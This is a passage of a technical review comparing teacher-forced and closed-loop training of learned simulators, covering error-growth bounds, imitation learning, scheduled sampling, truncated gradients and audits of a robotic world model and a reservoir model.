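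In one counterexample that satisfies all of the theorem's conditions, F(x, y) = (0.9x, 1.3y), G(x, y) = (0.9x + 0.001, 1.3y), and every run starts at y = 0. The one-step error is 0.001 at every state, and both maps have L = 1.3. Since y stays at zero in both runs and the error in x never exceeds 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, the gap with distance as the loss stays below 0.01 at any horizon. The expression in the corollary, however, exceeds 27 million at T = 100. The error stays small because the network makes no errors in y, the only direction in which the map stretches differences.

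The corollary also conflicts with the paper's own definition of a reservoir state. Etienam and colleagues apply the corollary to gas saturation, the share of gas in each cell, which has to lie between 0 and 1, so its error can't grow exponentially for long. The example with a = 1.3 does confirm their weaker remark that a network with a small teacher-forced loss can have a very large closed-loop loss when L exceeds 1.

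Their measurements don't support the stronger claim. They score predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average over all runs. For gas saturation, the teacher-forced network's score fell to about 0.38 near day 1,250. Their argument is circular because they estimated L ≈ 1.15 from the slope of this decline and then presented the decline as something the bound had accurately predicted. Their figures are also inconsistent. With their ε of 0.003, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.087 after 12 steps (they report 0.12), but they convert the observed score into a relative error of about 0.79. That error is nine times the calculated bound, so at least one of the estimates or the conversion must be wrong.

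### Quadratic and linear growth in imitation learning

The problem was familiar in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's recorded decisions, such as a driver's steering. The learned rule for choosing actions, called a policy, affects which states come next, much as a simulator's outputs become its inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the standard guarantee for such a policy worsens with the square of the number of steps the policy runs.

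Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. At each of the T steps, the policy makes its first mistake with probability at most about ε. It may then be in unfamiliar states and incur a loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most T × ε × T = T²ε.

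Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that amounts to teacher forcing. A model predicts the next item of a sequence with error rate ε when it receives the correct previous item. When it receives its own output instead, the expected number of mistakes over T items is

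T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula applies, for example, to a sequence of zeros and ones in which the model should repeat the last item but flips it with probability ε. When the model runs on its own outputs, an error persists until another flip restores the correct value. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the model makes one mistake on average when given correct inputs and about 29 when given its own outputs.

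Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. It runs the current policy, records what the expert would have done in each state the policy reached, adds these records to the data and trains again. If the resulting policy has error rate ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost relative to the expert is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most linearly with T. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again even though the policy was trained on the states it visits. For a learned simulator, a solver restarted from the predicted states takes the place of the expert, and recovery corresponds to the true map damping errors.

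The quadratic bound doesn't carry over directly to simulators because it counts wrong actions. A network with continuous outputs is slightly wrong at every step, so ε would be 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system damps disturbances both by itself and under the expert's control. They construct two systems, each with its own expert, whose recordings are too alike for the learner to tell which system it faces. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the recordings well destabilises at least one of them. They also prove that plain imitation avoids this growth if the expert's recorded states are spread widely enough, just as a small spread in y would have determined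 a in the example above.

### Is the training objective at fault?

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the same argument about networks that generate text. An early mistake can take such a network to a part of the state space it did not encounter in training, where it makes further mistakes. During training, their method, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses either the true word or the network's own prediction as each next input, and uses predictions more often as training goes on. On image captions it raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6.

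They also ran a control that replaced true words with random ones, unrelated to the network's own mistakes. This raised the score to 29.2, an increase of about a fifth of the full gain. On CIDEr, another overlap measure, the random words produced about half of the full gain. Part of the benefit therefore came simply from disturbing the inputs. In a second task, sentence parsing, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether the method had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and use.

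Parthipan and colleagues report the same disagreement in atmospheric modelling. The common belief is that simulators fail because training conditions on true states. The rival view comes from Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, who argues that true inputs are simply what maximum likelihood requires. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each item given the true items before it:

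p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) p(w₂ | w₁) … p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The same reasoning applies to simulators because minimising the squared one-step error is equivalent to maximum likelihood for normally distributed errors with fixed variance. On this view, a model that fails on its own outputs has generalised poorly and needs better regularisation. Regularisation restricts or disturbs training in ways that favour simpler, more robust solutions, and training on the model's own predictions would be one form of it among others.

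Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling can make a model worse. Once a sampled word has replaced the true one, the next target no longer depends on the model's input, so even with unlimited data, the best model under this loss partly ignores what came before. This objection matters less for a deterministic simulator, where a perfect model's prediction is the true state, but it does apply when the recorded state doesn't fully determine the next one, as with weather on a coarse grid. Huszár instead attributes models' failure on their own predictions to likelihood itself, which penalises a model heavily for missing something that occurs in the data but only lightly for producing things that never occur.

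The thin-data example supports part of each view. Schmidt is right that the one-step loss doesn't favour a wrong map, since the true map minimises it. But if the data all lie on y = 0, infinitely many other maps minimise it too, and more data from that line can't separate them. The error on held-out recordings is as low as in training, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. The closed-loop loss depends on a, so it can distinguish between maps with the same one-step loss.

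To tell the explanations apart in a particular simulator, one can first check whether the network is less accurate on its own outputs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, did this for language models by dividing the error in the next-word probabilities after model-written text by the error after real text. The true probabilities for human language are unknown, so they used an existing model as the true distribution. The ratios were only about 1.01 to 1.02 and didn't grow with the length of the text. The models also recovered from text with its words shuffled. The same ratio for a simulator is êₙ/eₙ, and measuring it requires restarting the solver from predicted states. The result for language may not carry over to simulators, because every word a model picks is valid and many continuations are acceptable, whereas a simulator's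 small numerical errors stay in the state.

If the ratio stays near 1 while the rollout error grows, the true system is amplifying the errors and a shift in inputs isn't the main problem. When no solver can be restarted, Parthipan and colleagues instead train a second model that forecasts each future time directly from the starting state, and compare its forecasts with the simulator's. On Lorenz 63, a chaotic system with three variables, the forecasts differed clearly early in the run but agreed after about 200 steps, when chaos had made both equally uninformative. Only the early difference points to a fault in the simulator that better training might fix.

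A ratio well above 1 still doesn't settle the dispute, because Schmidt would call it poor generalisation. A more decisive experiment would keep the one-step loss but add training data from solver steps that start away from the recorded trajectories. If the rollouts then succeed, the objective was sound and the original data covered too few states. Parthipan and colleagues cite evidence for this explanation from Balogh and colleagues, who stabilised simulators by training on states away from the attractor. A further experiment would compare training on the network's own errors with training on random disturbances of the same size, as the random-word control did for captions. If only the network's own errors helped, general regularisation couldn't be the whole explanation.

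Such controls have been rare. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), which uses imitation learning theory to defend the exposure-bias account, notes that researchers who proposed remedies had reported better results without showing that less exposure bias caused them. For physics simulators, List and colleagues separate two effects of training on rollouts. In one version, the network receives its own predictions as inputs, but no gradient passes back through the earlier steps. Any improvement over teacher forcing then comes from the changed inputs, since the network gets no signal about how its earlier predictions affected later errors.

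## How closed-loop training works

Both effects, the changed inputs and the gradient through earlier predictions, follow from the steps of the algorithm.

### One training step

Each update of the network's parameters θ takes five operations:

1. Choose a recorded trajectory and a starting time at random, and set x̂₀ to the true state x₀ at that time.
2. Apply the network m times, each time to its own latest output, to obtain x̂₁, …, x̂ₘ. Known inputs such as well rates still come from the record.
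3. Compare every prediction with the recorded state for the same time. The loss is (1/m) Σ ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖², with n running from 1 to m.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ by working backwards from the last step to the first (backpropagation).
5. Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then start again from another true state.

With m = 1, this is teacher forcing. Developers often choose an m far below the horizon they need, as with the Robotic World Model. They do so partly to save memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of all m passes, and partly because of how the gradient behaves when m is large.

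The parameters affect x̂ₙ₊₁ = G(x̂ₙ) directly, through the latest application of G, and indirectly, through the input x̂ₙ, which the same network produced. By the chain rule,

dx̂ₙ₊₁/dθ = Ĵₙ dx̂ₙ/dθ + Dₙ

where Ĵₙ is the Jacobian of G at the predicted state x̂ₙ, and Dₙ is the derivative of G(x̂ₙ) with respect to θ when the input stays fixed. The starting state doesn't depend on θ, so unrolling gives

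dx̂ₙ/dθ = Σ Ĵₙ₋₁ Ĵₙ₋₂ … Ĵⱼ₊₁ Dⱼ, with j running from 0 to n − 1.

The gradient of the loss is the sum of these derivatives, each multiplied by the rollout error at that step. The formula for the derivatives has the same form as the one for the rollout error, with Dⱼ in place of the one-step errors. A network that amplifies its errors in a rollout therefore tends to amplify its gradients in training.

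For G(x) = ax, the only parameter is a, and x̂ₙ = aⁿx₀. The derivative of x̂ₙ with respect to a is naⁿ⁻¹x₀. At a = 1.2 and 30 steps, this is 30 × 1.2²⁹x₀, or about 5,900x₀, so a change of 0.001 in a moves the final state by about 6x₀. At a = 0.8 and 30 steps, the derivative is only about 0.05x₀, so no single step size for updating a suits both cases.

A common remedy is to limit gradient size. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (2026), which trains a coarse fluid simulator on long rollouts, clips every gradient to a norm of 1 and scales down unusually large ones further. Clipping prevents huge updates but doesn't change the gradient's direction, which the largest Jacobian products still dominate.

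The problem can arise even when the true system is stable. List and colleagues point out that an untrained network may behave chaotically whatever system it is meant to imitate. They also cite a theorem that a chaotic network's Jacobian product grows without limit as the rollout gets longer, for almost every starting state on the attractor.

### The target is the recorded state

The loss in step 3 compares x̂ₙ₊₁ with the recorded xₙ₊₁, not with F(x̂ₙ), the state that the true map would produce from the network's own, slightly wrong input. Closed-loop training therefore trains the network to correct errors in its input as well as to imitate F on new inputs.

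If the true map is F(x) = 1.1x and a recording starts at 1, the next two states are 1.1 and 1.21. If the network's first prediction is 1.2, F would map that to 1.32, but the target for the second step is still 1.21. A network that matches F at 1.2 therefore has an error of 0.11 under this loss, while one that returns 1.21 has no error, even though it differs from F there by 0.11.

*Same Target, Different Origins* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a one-step prediction and a longer rollout reach the same target from different starting times. In the example, the recorded input 1.1 and the predicted input 1.2 share the target 1.21. The loss is therefore lowest if the learned map is flat between these inputs, but F has a slope of 1.1.

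A perfect network has no error to cancel, so F itself still gives a loss of zero. The conflict matters for networks that can't be perfect. Suppose the first prediction is x₁ + d, where the error d averages zero, is unrelated to x₁ and can't be trained away. If the next step multiplies its input by a, its mean squared error is

(a − 1.1)² s² + a² σ²

where s² is the mean square of x₁ and σ² that of d. The minimum lies at

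a = 1.1 s²/(s² + σ²).

When σ is a tenth of s, the best a is 1.089, close to the true value of 1.1. When σ is half of s, the best a is 0.88, so the learned map contracts although the true map expands, and its one-step error at a true state x is 0.22|x|. In statistics, the same formula describes attenuation, the flattening of a fitted slope when the inputs are noisy. This calculation covers only the second step. The first step starts from a true state and pulls a back towards 1.1, so training on both steps gives a value in between.

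A small experiment shows a similar trade-off between early and late accuracy. In *APEBench*, Koehler, Westermann and colleagues (2024) trained a two-weight network to move a wave along a line at constant speed. They compared it with the upwind method, a simple numerical scheme that also combines two neighbouring grid values. After one-step training, the network beat the upwind method for the first 13 steps and then diverged. Training on 20-step rollouts kept it ahead after 30 steps but made its first-step error 11% larger. Longer training rollouts also brought the two weights closer to those of the upwind method, from a distance of 0.034 with one-step training to 0.01 with 50-step training.

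### Asking the solver instead

One can remove the incentive to cancel errors by restarting the reference solver at every state the network visits. The loss becomes

(1/m) Σ ‖G(x̂ₙ) − F(x̂ₙ)‖², with n running from 0 to m − 1.

This is the mean square of êₙ, the one-step error at the visited states, rather than of the rollout error δₙ. In the example, the target for the input 1.2 becomes 1.32, and the best slope is 1.1 for any σ.

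Koehler and colleagues call this variant the diverted chain. They fit it into a single formula with two settings, the length of the network's rollout and the length of a solver run that branches off from it. If the solver runs alongside the network for the whole rollout, its states are the recorded targets, which it can compute before training. If the solver restarts after every network step and runs for one step, the result is the diverted chain.

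The diverted chain needs a solver that accepts the network's states and runs throughout training. In Koehler and colleagues' version, the solver must also be differentiable, because the target F(x̂ₙ) depends on the network's parameters through x̂ₙ. Treating the visited states as constants removes this requirement and makes the method similar to DAgger. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) reports five-step diverted-chain training on three one-dimensional equations. This training improved long-term accuracy without the loss of short-term accuracy that recorded targets can cause, as one would expect if it doesn't push the network's map away from F. But a network that accurately imitates F(x) = 1.1x also multiplies its errors by 1.1 at each step, so the diverted chain can't prevent that growth.

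Recorded targets cause a different difficulty when the system is random, because two runs from the same state should separate and a good simulator's rollout will therefore depart from the recording. Minartz, Poels and colleagues (2023) write in *Equivariant Neural Simulators for Stochastic Spatiotemporal Dynamics* that this divergence is desirable but "ruins the training signal". Their simulator draws random variables at each step. During training, a second network receives the recorded next state and selects those variables so that the rollout roughly follows the recording. They score every step but backpropagate through only one.

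Other recent work keeps the recorded targets but changes the loss. Li and colleagues penalize differences between the network's internal states when rollouts from different starting times reach the same target. *HERO* (2026) compares the current rollout with failures from earlier in training to give some samples more weight. The direction of each sample's gradient still comes from the distance to the recorded trajectory.

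### Truncated backpropagation

Most variants of closed-loop training either roll the model out for m steps but backpropagate through only some of them, or replace some of the predicted states in the rollout with true states.

| Method | Input after the first step | Steps scored | How far back the gradient goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full closed-loop training | own prediction | all | to the start |
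| Truncated backpropagation | own prediction | all | at most K steps |
| Unrolling without gradients through time | own prediction | all | one step |
| Pushforward | own prediction | last | one step |
| Scheduled sampling | true state with probability p, otherwise own prediction | all | to the latest true input |

Truncated backpropagation divides a rollout into windows of K steps. Etienam and colleagues' Norne network still runs through the whole production history, but the algorithm backpropagates the loss separately for each window when that window ends. It then passes the predicted state to the next window, detached from the calculations that produced it. Memory use therefore depends on K instead of the full length of the rollout. For their later reservoir model, they used K = 10 in rollouts of 20 steps.

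The shortened gradient is biased because it leaves out the effect of early predictions on later errors. Etienam and colleagues bound this bias in the Norne paper. If no Jacobian stretches a difference by more than ρ, with ρ below 1, a product of s Jacobians stretches it by at most ρˢ. If all the discarded products contain at least K Jacobians, the bias is at most

C(ρᴷ + ρᴷ⁺¹ + …) = Cρᴷ/(1 − ρ)

where C bounds the remaining factors, namely the size of Dⱼ and of the loss's derivative. At K = 10 the factor multiplying C is about 0.002 for ρ = 0.5 and about 12 for ρ = 0.95. The corresponding bound for the whole gradient is C/(1 − ρ), or 2C and 20C. Truncation therefore discards about 0.1% of the bound in the first case and 60% in the second.

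However, this proof doesn't match the paper's algorithm. It holds if the loss at every step travels back K steps, which requires overlapping windows. The algorithm uses separate windows, so the first loss in a new window loses even the product that contains a single Jacobian. Averaging over all positions in a window gives a factor of

ρ(1 − ρᴷ) / (K(1 − ρ)²).

At K = 10, this is about 0.2 for ρ = 0.5, which is a hundred times the stated figure, and about 15 for ρ = 0.95. For large K it shrinks only as 1/K, while the published bound shrinks exponentially. Overlapping windows would restore the smaller bound but require roughly K times as many backward steps.

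The correction also affects the choice of K. Etienam and colleagues balance the bias against random variation in the gradient, which they assume is proportional to K/T, where T is the rollout length. They conclude that the best K grows with the logarithm of T. With separate windows and the same assumption about variation, the best K grows with the cube root of T.

The theorem has a second gap, because it requires the Jacobian norm to be at most ρ only on average. Suppose the norm is 1.5 at every step in half of the runs and 0.1 at every step in the other half. The average norm is 0.8, but the average product over ten steps can be about 29. The bound holds if every Jacobian has norm at most ρ, which is a much stronger condition.

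Truncation is therefore reliable when the network already contracts strongly, but developers have most reason to use it when the network does not, because the full gradient then explodes. In the example with a = 1.2, all 30 terms of the derivative equal 1.2²⁹x₀, so keeping only the last ten gives a third of the correct value.

### The pushforward trick

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, cut the gradient after a single step. Their pushforward trick runs the network for two steps and treats the first prediction as a constant. It adds the error of the second prediction to the usual one-step loss:

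‖G(x₀) − x₁‖² + ‖G(x̂₁) − x₂‖², with x̂₁ = G(x₀) fixed in the second term.

The first prediction's error disturbs the input, and is more useful than random noise because it has the form of the network's real errors (a later section covers training with noise). *BubbleML* (2023), a collection of boiling simulations, extends the procedure to any number of steps before the scored one.

Brandstetter and colleagues found it important to block the gradient through the first step. This saved time and also seemed to make training more stable, though they were not sure why. They suggest that the disturbances have to stay large enough to be useful, and that letting the gradient through would train the first step to shrink them.

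The choice of target matters here too. With x̂₁ fixed, the second term can fall only if the network maps a wrong input closer to the recorded state. Brandstetter and colleagues describe this as reducing κ in

‖G(x₀ + d) − x₁‖ < κ‖d‖,

the factor by which the network damps a disturbance d. For F(x) = 1.1x, a perfect imitation has an error of exactly 1.1‖d‖ on the left-hand side, so a κ of 1 or less requires a departure from F. The pushforward trick suits systems that damp disturbances themselves, and it may distort those that amplify them.

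### Separating the inputs from the gradient

List and colleagues compared one-step training, unrolling without gradients through time, and unrolling with the full gradient. The two unrolled versions ran the same forward simulation and scored the same predictions, so they differed only in the backward pass.

Most of the tests were correction tasks, in which a coarse solver takes each step and a network corrects the result. They covered the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the flow behind a cylinder, and two-dimensional turbulence. The study trained more than 400 networks, typically 8 to 20 per setup, and the networks within a setup differed only in their random initial weights. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, List and colleagues also gave one-step training m times as many samples per update, to match the number of states in m-step unrolled training. The extra samples did not help, so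 more data alone does not explain the benefit of unrolling for this equation.

On correction tasks, unrolling without gradients through time reduced the average error by 33% relative to one-step training. For unrolling with the full gradient, the paper reports a 92% improvement over one-step training in one passage and "another 15%" beyond the 33% in another. These figures agree if the 15% means percentage points. The total reduction is then 48%, so the one-step error is 1/0.52 = 1.92 times the full-gradient error, or 92% larger. On prediction tasks, where the network computes the whole step, unrolling without gradients through time reduced the error by 41%, and the full gradient improved on that by a further 30%.

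If this reading is right, changing the inputs therefore produced about two thirds of the gain on correction tasks. But the version without gradients through time also used recorded targets, and it could not learn to make an earlier prediction more accurate to improve later ones. Its gain may come from imitating F better at the visited states, from learning to cancel errors, or both. A diverted-chain version without gradients through time would separate these explanations.

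The effect also varied with network size, which the averages don't show. Among the prediction networks, the smallest did best when trained without gradients through time. On correction tasks, large networks gained less from unrolling without gradients, and some did worse than after one-step training. List and colleagues suggest that the attractors of large networks are already close to the true one, so there is little shift to remove, but the gradient is still just as inaccurate.

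Whether the network predicted each step alone or corrected a solver's output affected accuracy more than the choice of gradient did. Adding a coarse solver, even one that can't pass gradients, made networks of the same size and design 13.3 times as accurate on average.

They also varied the number of unrolled steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, starting each run from the same network trained on single steps. A small error in this system grows by a factor of e in about 12 steps. Training broke down beyond 6 steps without gradients through time and beyond 18 steps with them. The number of terms in the gradient helps explain the difference. The full gradient of an m-step rollout has m(m + 1)/2 terms, and only m remain without gradients through time. This leaves 6 of 21 terms at 6 steps and 18 of 171 at 18 steps. The missing terms contain the longest Jacobian products, which eventually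 make the full gradient unstable.

### Reaching longer horizons gradually

A horizon curriculum starts with short rollouts and lengthens them as the network improves. List and colleagues used 1, 2 and then 4 steps for turbulence, and 1, 4 and then 16 for the cylinder. Starting at the full length gave worse networks, because an untrained network's rollouts can diverge and ruin the gradient. The simplest curriculum has two stages. *Surrogate models for Rock-Fluid Interaction* (2026) trains on single steps first and then on rollouts of fixed length, and the second stage reaches its best result within a few passes through the data. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* also uses a curriculum, and saves memory by computing gradients from only a few of the steps in each long rollout.

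A curriculum may remove much of the need to shorten the gradient. List and colleagues compared several ways of training with six unrolled steps. Without a curriculum, leaving out the first step's loss and gradient, as pushforward does, worked slightly better than using the full gradient, but splitting the gradient into two or three sections did not. Using the full gradient with a curriculum worked better than all of these methods.

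Scheduled sampling lengthens rollouts during training by gradually lowering p, the probability that the next input is the true state rather than the model's own prediction. Each true state ends one rollout and starts another, so the average rollout lasts 1/p steps, or 2 steps at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.1.

A replay buffer stores predicted states, each with its trajectory and time, so that the network can train on states from late in a rollout without running a long rollout for every update. Each update draws a state from the buffer, applies the network once, scores the prediction against the recorded state for the next time, and adds the prediction to the buffer. After many updates, the buffer contains states from far into a rollout, although each gradient covers only a single step. Some of these states come from older versions of the network, so they may not reflect the errors the current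 network makes. Because the targets are recorded states, the network also has to correct more error in one step when a stored state has drifted further from its recorded trajectory.

### Feeding predictions back less often

Temporal bundling, which Brandstetter and colleagues introduced together with the pushforward trick, also reduces the number of times a simulator's output becomes its input. The network predicts q future states per call, so a rollout needs only 1/q as many calls. *BubbleML* gives the usual argument that fewer calls should slow error accumulation because each call adds some error.

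Making fewer calls doesn't reduce the system's own amplification of errors. For F(x) = 1.1x, the exact ten-step map multiplies differences by 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, and ten such calls multiply them by the same factor as 100 single steps. Any gain has to come from a smaller error per bundle. If a network with L = 1.1 makes a one-step error of ε, the bound after ten steps is 15.9ε. A ten-step bundle improves on that bound only if its error at the tenth step is below 15.9ε. With L = 1, the threshold is 10ε. A bundle this large may exceed the threshold because the network has to represent ten applications of F in one pass.

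*TB-Transolver* (2026) reports that bundling greatly reduces training time, but notes that studies disagree about its effect on autoregressive training and that choosing the bundle size in advance remains an open problem. The same trade-off applies to a simulator that takes larger time steps and skips the states in between. For three-dimensional turbulence, according to *TB-Transolver*, earlier work found that stability is related to how strongly the flow at one time correlates with the flow at the next. Some networks also reuse several predicted states at once. *DiffusionRollout* (2026), for example, predicts a segment of future states from a window of past states, then uses its predictions as the context for the next segment.

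At the extreme, a network can predict the state at time t directly from the starting state and t. It never takes its own predictions as input, so no error accumulates. But Brandstetter and colleagues point out that such networks aren't designed for times outside the training range, whereas an autoregressive simulator can always take another step.

Other designs feed back a compressed version of the state, called a latent state. An encoder compresses the starting state, a second network advances it, and a decoder produces a full state when needed. *Scalable Transformer for PDE Surrogate Modeling* (2023) takes several latent steps per call and compares this to temporal bundling. Zhang and colleagues encode only once, at the start. Errors in the latent state still accumulate, but the decoder's output is never fed back. A simulator that decodes and re-encodes at every step also feeds back the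 compression error. If that error were 0.001 per step, always in the same direction, and L were 1, it would add up to 0.1 after 100 steps, compared with 0.001 if the decoder only reads out the result.

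## What closed-loop training changes, as measured

Singh's audit of the Robotic World Model is the most detailed test of the two methods, comparing them on walks the networks had not seen in training. The developers had released one file with 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. The file does not mark where each run begins, but in ten rows every joint speed and joint command is exactly zero, which only a reset would produce. These rows split the recording into ten 20-second episodes. Singh trained on eight episodes and tested on the other two, repeating this for five rounds so that each episode was used for testing once. Each round produced three networks per method, 30 in all.

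Each test run starts from 32 recorded states and then predicts 368 steps under the recorded joint commands. Each episode fits two non-overlapping runs, for a total of 20 independent runs. Singh had earlier reported that closed-loop training did better at 8 steps ahead, based on overlapping runs, but withdrew the claim when independent runs were inconclusive at that horizon. For the new test, Singh set the longer horizon and the decision rule before training the networks.

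Each entry in the table is the error of networks trained on single steps divided by the error of networks trained on their own 8-step rollouts. A ratio above 1 means that closed-loop training gave the lower error, averaged over the whole rollout. In the last column, the training windows for the single-step networks contained only one step to predict.

| Rollout length | Teacher forcing / closed loop | One-step windows / 8-step windows |
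|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 24 steps | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 steps | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 368 steps | 5.0 | 5.4 |

At 368 steps, closed-loop training did better than teacher forcing on all ten episodes. If the methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about twice in a thousand tries. Teacher forcing has a smaller advantage at one step, where it did better on only six of the ten episodes.

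In physical units, the gain is more modest at two seconds, the horizon used for policy training. The joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees with teacher forcing and 3.4 with closed-loop training. The robot's position was off by 0.84 and 0.51 metres respectively, out of 1.5 metres travelled. Assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity gives a smaller position error, 0.45 metres. By 7.4 seconds, only the closed-loop networks predicted position more accurately than this assumption.

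Longer training didn't close the gap. With four times as many updates, the 100-step error fell from 0.576 to 0.464 for teacher forcing and from 0.251 to 0.181 for closed-loop training. After this longer training, the teacher-forced networks' error at 368 steps was 1.66 times that of a forecast that never changes, while the closed-loop networks' error was 2.8 times smaller than that forecast's. More data might matter more than more updates. Singh trained on about 8,000 steps of motion, whereas the developers report 6 million, and a small recording leaves more of the map undetermined under teacher forcing. The advantage of closed-loop training could therefore be smaller at full scale.

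The result also depends on the architecture. Teacher forcing was better at one step and worse at 100 steps in all five pairs of multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks) and all five pairs of Transformers. In five pairs of recurrent state-space models, which carry a compressed internal state, it was better at one step and was never worse at 100 steps.

### Growth rates and what they leave out

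Singh also measured the growth rate of a small difference between two runs, for networks trained on windows of different lengths. The last row gives each rate as the factor by which that difference changes over two seconds.

| Steps predicted per training window | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (per second) | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |
| Change over two seconds | × 3.4 | × 2.4 | × 0.42 | × 0.10 | × 0.06 |

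Networks trained one or two steps ahead amplified their own errors, while those trained eight or more steps ahead damped them. Networks trained on 32-step windows had the lowest error at 100 steps (0.19) but the highest at one step (0.10), the same trade-off that Koehler and colleagues found in their two-weight network. The comparison used only four independent runs, too few to identify the best window length.

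Singh explains the reversal between short and long horizons by these growth rates, but a rough calculation suggests that they account for only part of it. The calculation assumes that every step adds an error of constant size in the same direction, 14% smaller for the network trained on single steps, and that these errors then grow or shrink at the measured rates. It gives ratios of about 1.0 at 24 steps, 1.7 at 100 and 16 at 368, compared with the measured ratios of 1.8, 2.6 and 5.4 in the last column of the first table. The calculation probably overshoots at 368 steps because differences can't keep growing exponentially once they are as large as the motion itself. The shortfall at 24 steps suggests that the network trained on single steps also makes larger new errors at the states it visits, or that differences grow faster at first than their long-run average.

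The growth rate predicts accuracy poorly in other cases too. The developers' released network has a rate of +0.70 per second, higher than any in the table, yet its 100-step error is half that of predicting no change (0.40 against 0.80). It was trained on about 750 times as much data, which may have included these same runs. Conversely, of the 97 networks in Singh's main comparison, 17 did worse than predicting no change over 100 steps, and 15 of those had a growth rate at or below zero.

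A network can contract and still fail. When Singh pruned a network by setting the smallest 30% of its weights to zero, the network kept 90% of its advantage over the no-change forecast at one step and 39% at 100 steps. At 368 steps it was worse than the no-change forecast. The growth rate barely changed (+0.03 per second, within the uncertainty). Damping limits how long an error persists, but pruning makes the new error at each step larger, and a contracting network can settle on a wrong trajectory.

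One-step error was a misleading guide for choosing between training methods. Among the 57 networks that Singh trained without later compression, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error (rank correlation −0.50). Across all 97 networks, 8-step error was a much better guide to 100-step error, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

### Better forecasts without better walking

The Robotic World Model is meant for training walking controllers, so Singh also trained policies inside several simulators and ran them in a separate physics model of the robot. The developers' policy walked there, falling in 1 of 80 episodes. Policies trained in three of Singh's networks fell in every episode. Yet those networks had predicted higher rewards for them (3.79 to 5.13) than the released network had predicted for its policy (2.07).

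These three networks were accurate on held-out recordings, but a policy in training chooses its own commands and soon leaves the recorded states. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did. The recording contains no falls, so the networks almost never predicted one. The developers' closed-loop training doesn't address this, because only the network that predicts the robot's state trains on its own rollouts. A second network, which predicts foot contacts and the end of an episode, trains only on true states.

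Singh also briefly trained copies of the released network on data from the new physics model. All 18 copies predicted that physics better than the original at 1 and 8 steps, but only two had a lower error at 100 steps. Despite these short-range gains, 13 of the copies gave policies that failed. With walking data and the original learning rate, the failures began somewhere between 5 and 20 updates, whether the training windows used rollouts or single steps.

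Longer-range accuracy wasn't enough either. A simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps was more accurate than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but not at 368. The developers' policy fell in 39% of the episodes simulated by Singh's network and in none of those simulated by the released one. That policy walks well in the physics model, but the physics model predicted the recording poorly. After 100 steps of recorded commands, its error was 1.04, compared with 0.69 for predicting no change. It is still unclear whether the 100-step error ranks simulators by the quality of their policies. Across the released network and its 18 copies, the correlation was 0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

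### Two changes at once on the Norne field

The network with closed-loop training also did better in the Norne reservoir experiment, but Etienam and colleagues trained it with a physics penalty that the teacher-forced network lacked. This penalty increases the loss by the amount each prediction violates the solver's equations. The table gives both networks' R² scores over the full production history.

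| Quantity | Teacher forcing | Closed loop with physics penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gas saturation | falls to 0.38 | stays above 0.90 |
| Oil saturation | falls from about 1.00 to 0.96 | stays above 0.99 |
| Pressure | dips to 0.72, later about 0.80 | about 0.80 |
| Water saturation | levels off at about 0.755 | rises from 0.753 to 0.776 |

The gain is large for gas and small for the rest. For water, the second network's score was already low at the start, at 0.753, and then rose, so its shortfall can't come mainly from errors that build up over the rollout. For pressure, the two networks were equally good after day 2,100.

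Even the gas result doesn't show what closed-loop training contributed. The physics penalty alone could have stabilised the second network, which also trained for about 60 minutes, compared with 15 for the first. Etienam and colleagues also trained a closed-loop network without the penalty, but they report only its training time, about 30 minutes. Its accuracy would separate the effect of closed-loop training from that of the penalty, especially if compared with the accuracy of a teacher-forced network trained with the penalty.

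Their theory doesn't fill this gap. Their proposition that closed-loop training improves stability assumes that such training lowers the average stretching factor on the predicted states. For gas, they state that L fell below 1, but they infer this from a theorem about the penalty, not from the trained network's Jacobian. A later section examines the theorem's conditions.

The claimed numerical agreement for the teacher-forced network is circular because L = 1.15 was fitted to the decline it is used to explain. For 12 steps, Etienam and colleagues also use 5.8 for L¹² − 1 when the correct value is 4.35, which gives a relative error of 0.12 instead of 0.087.

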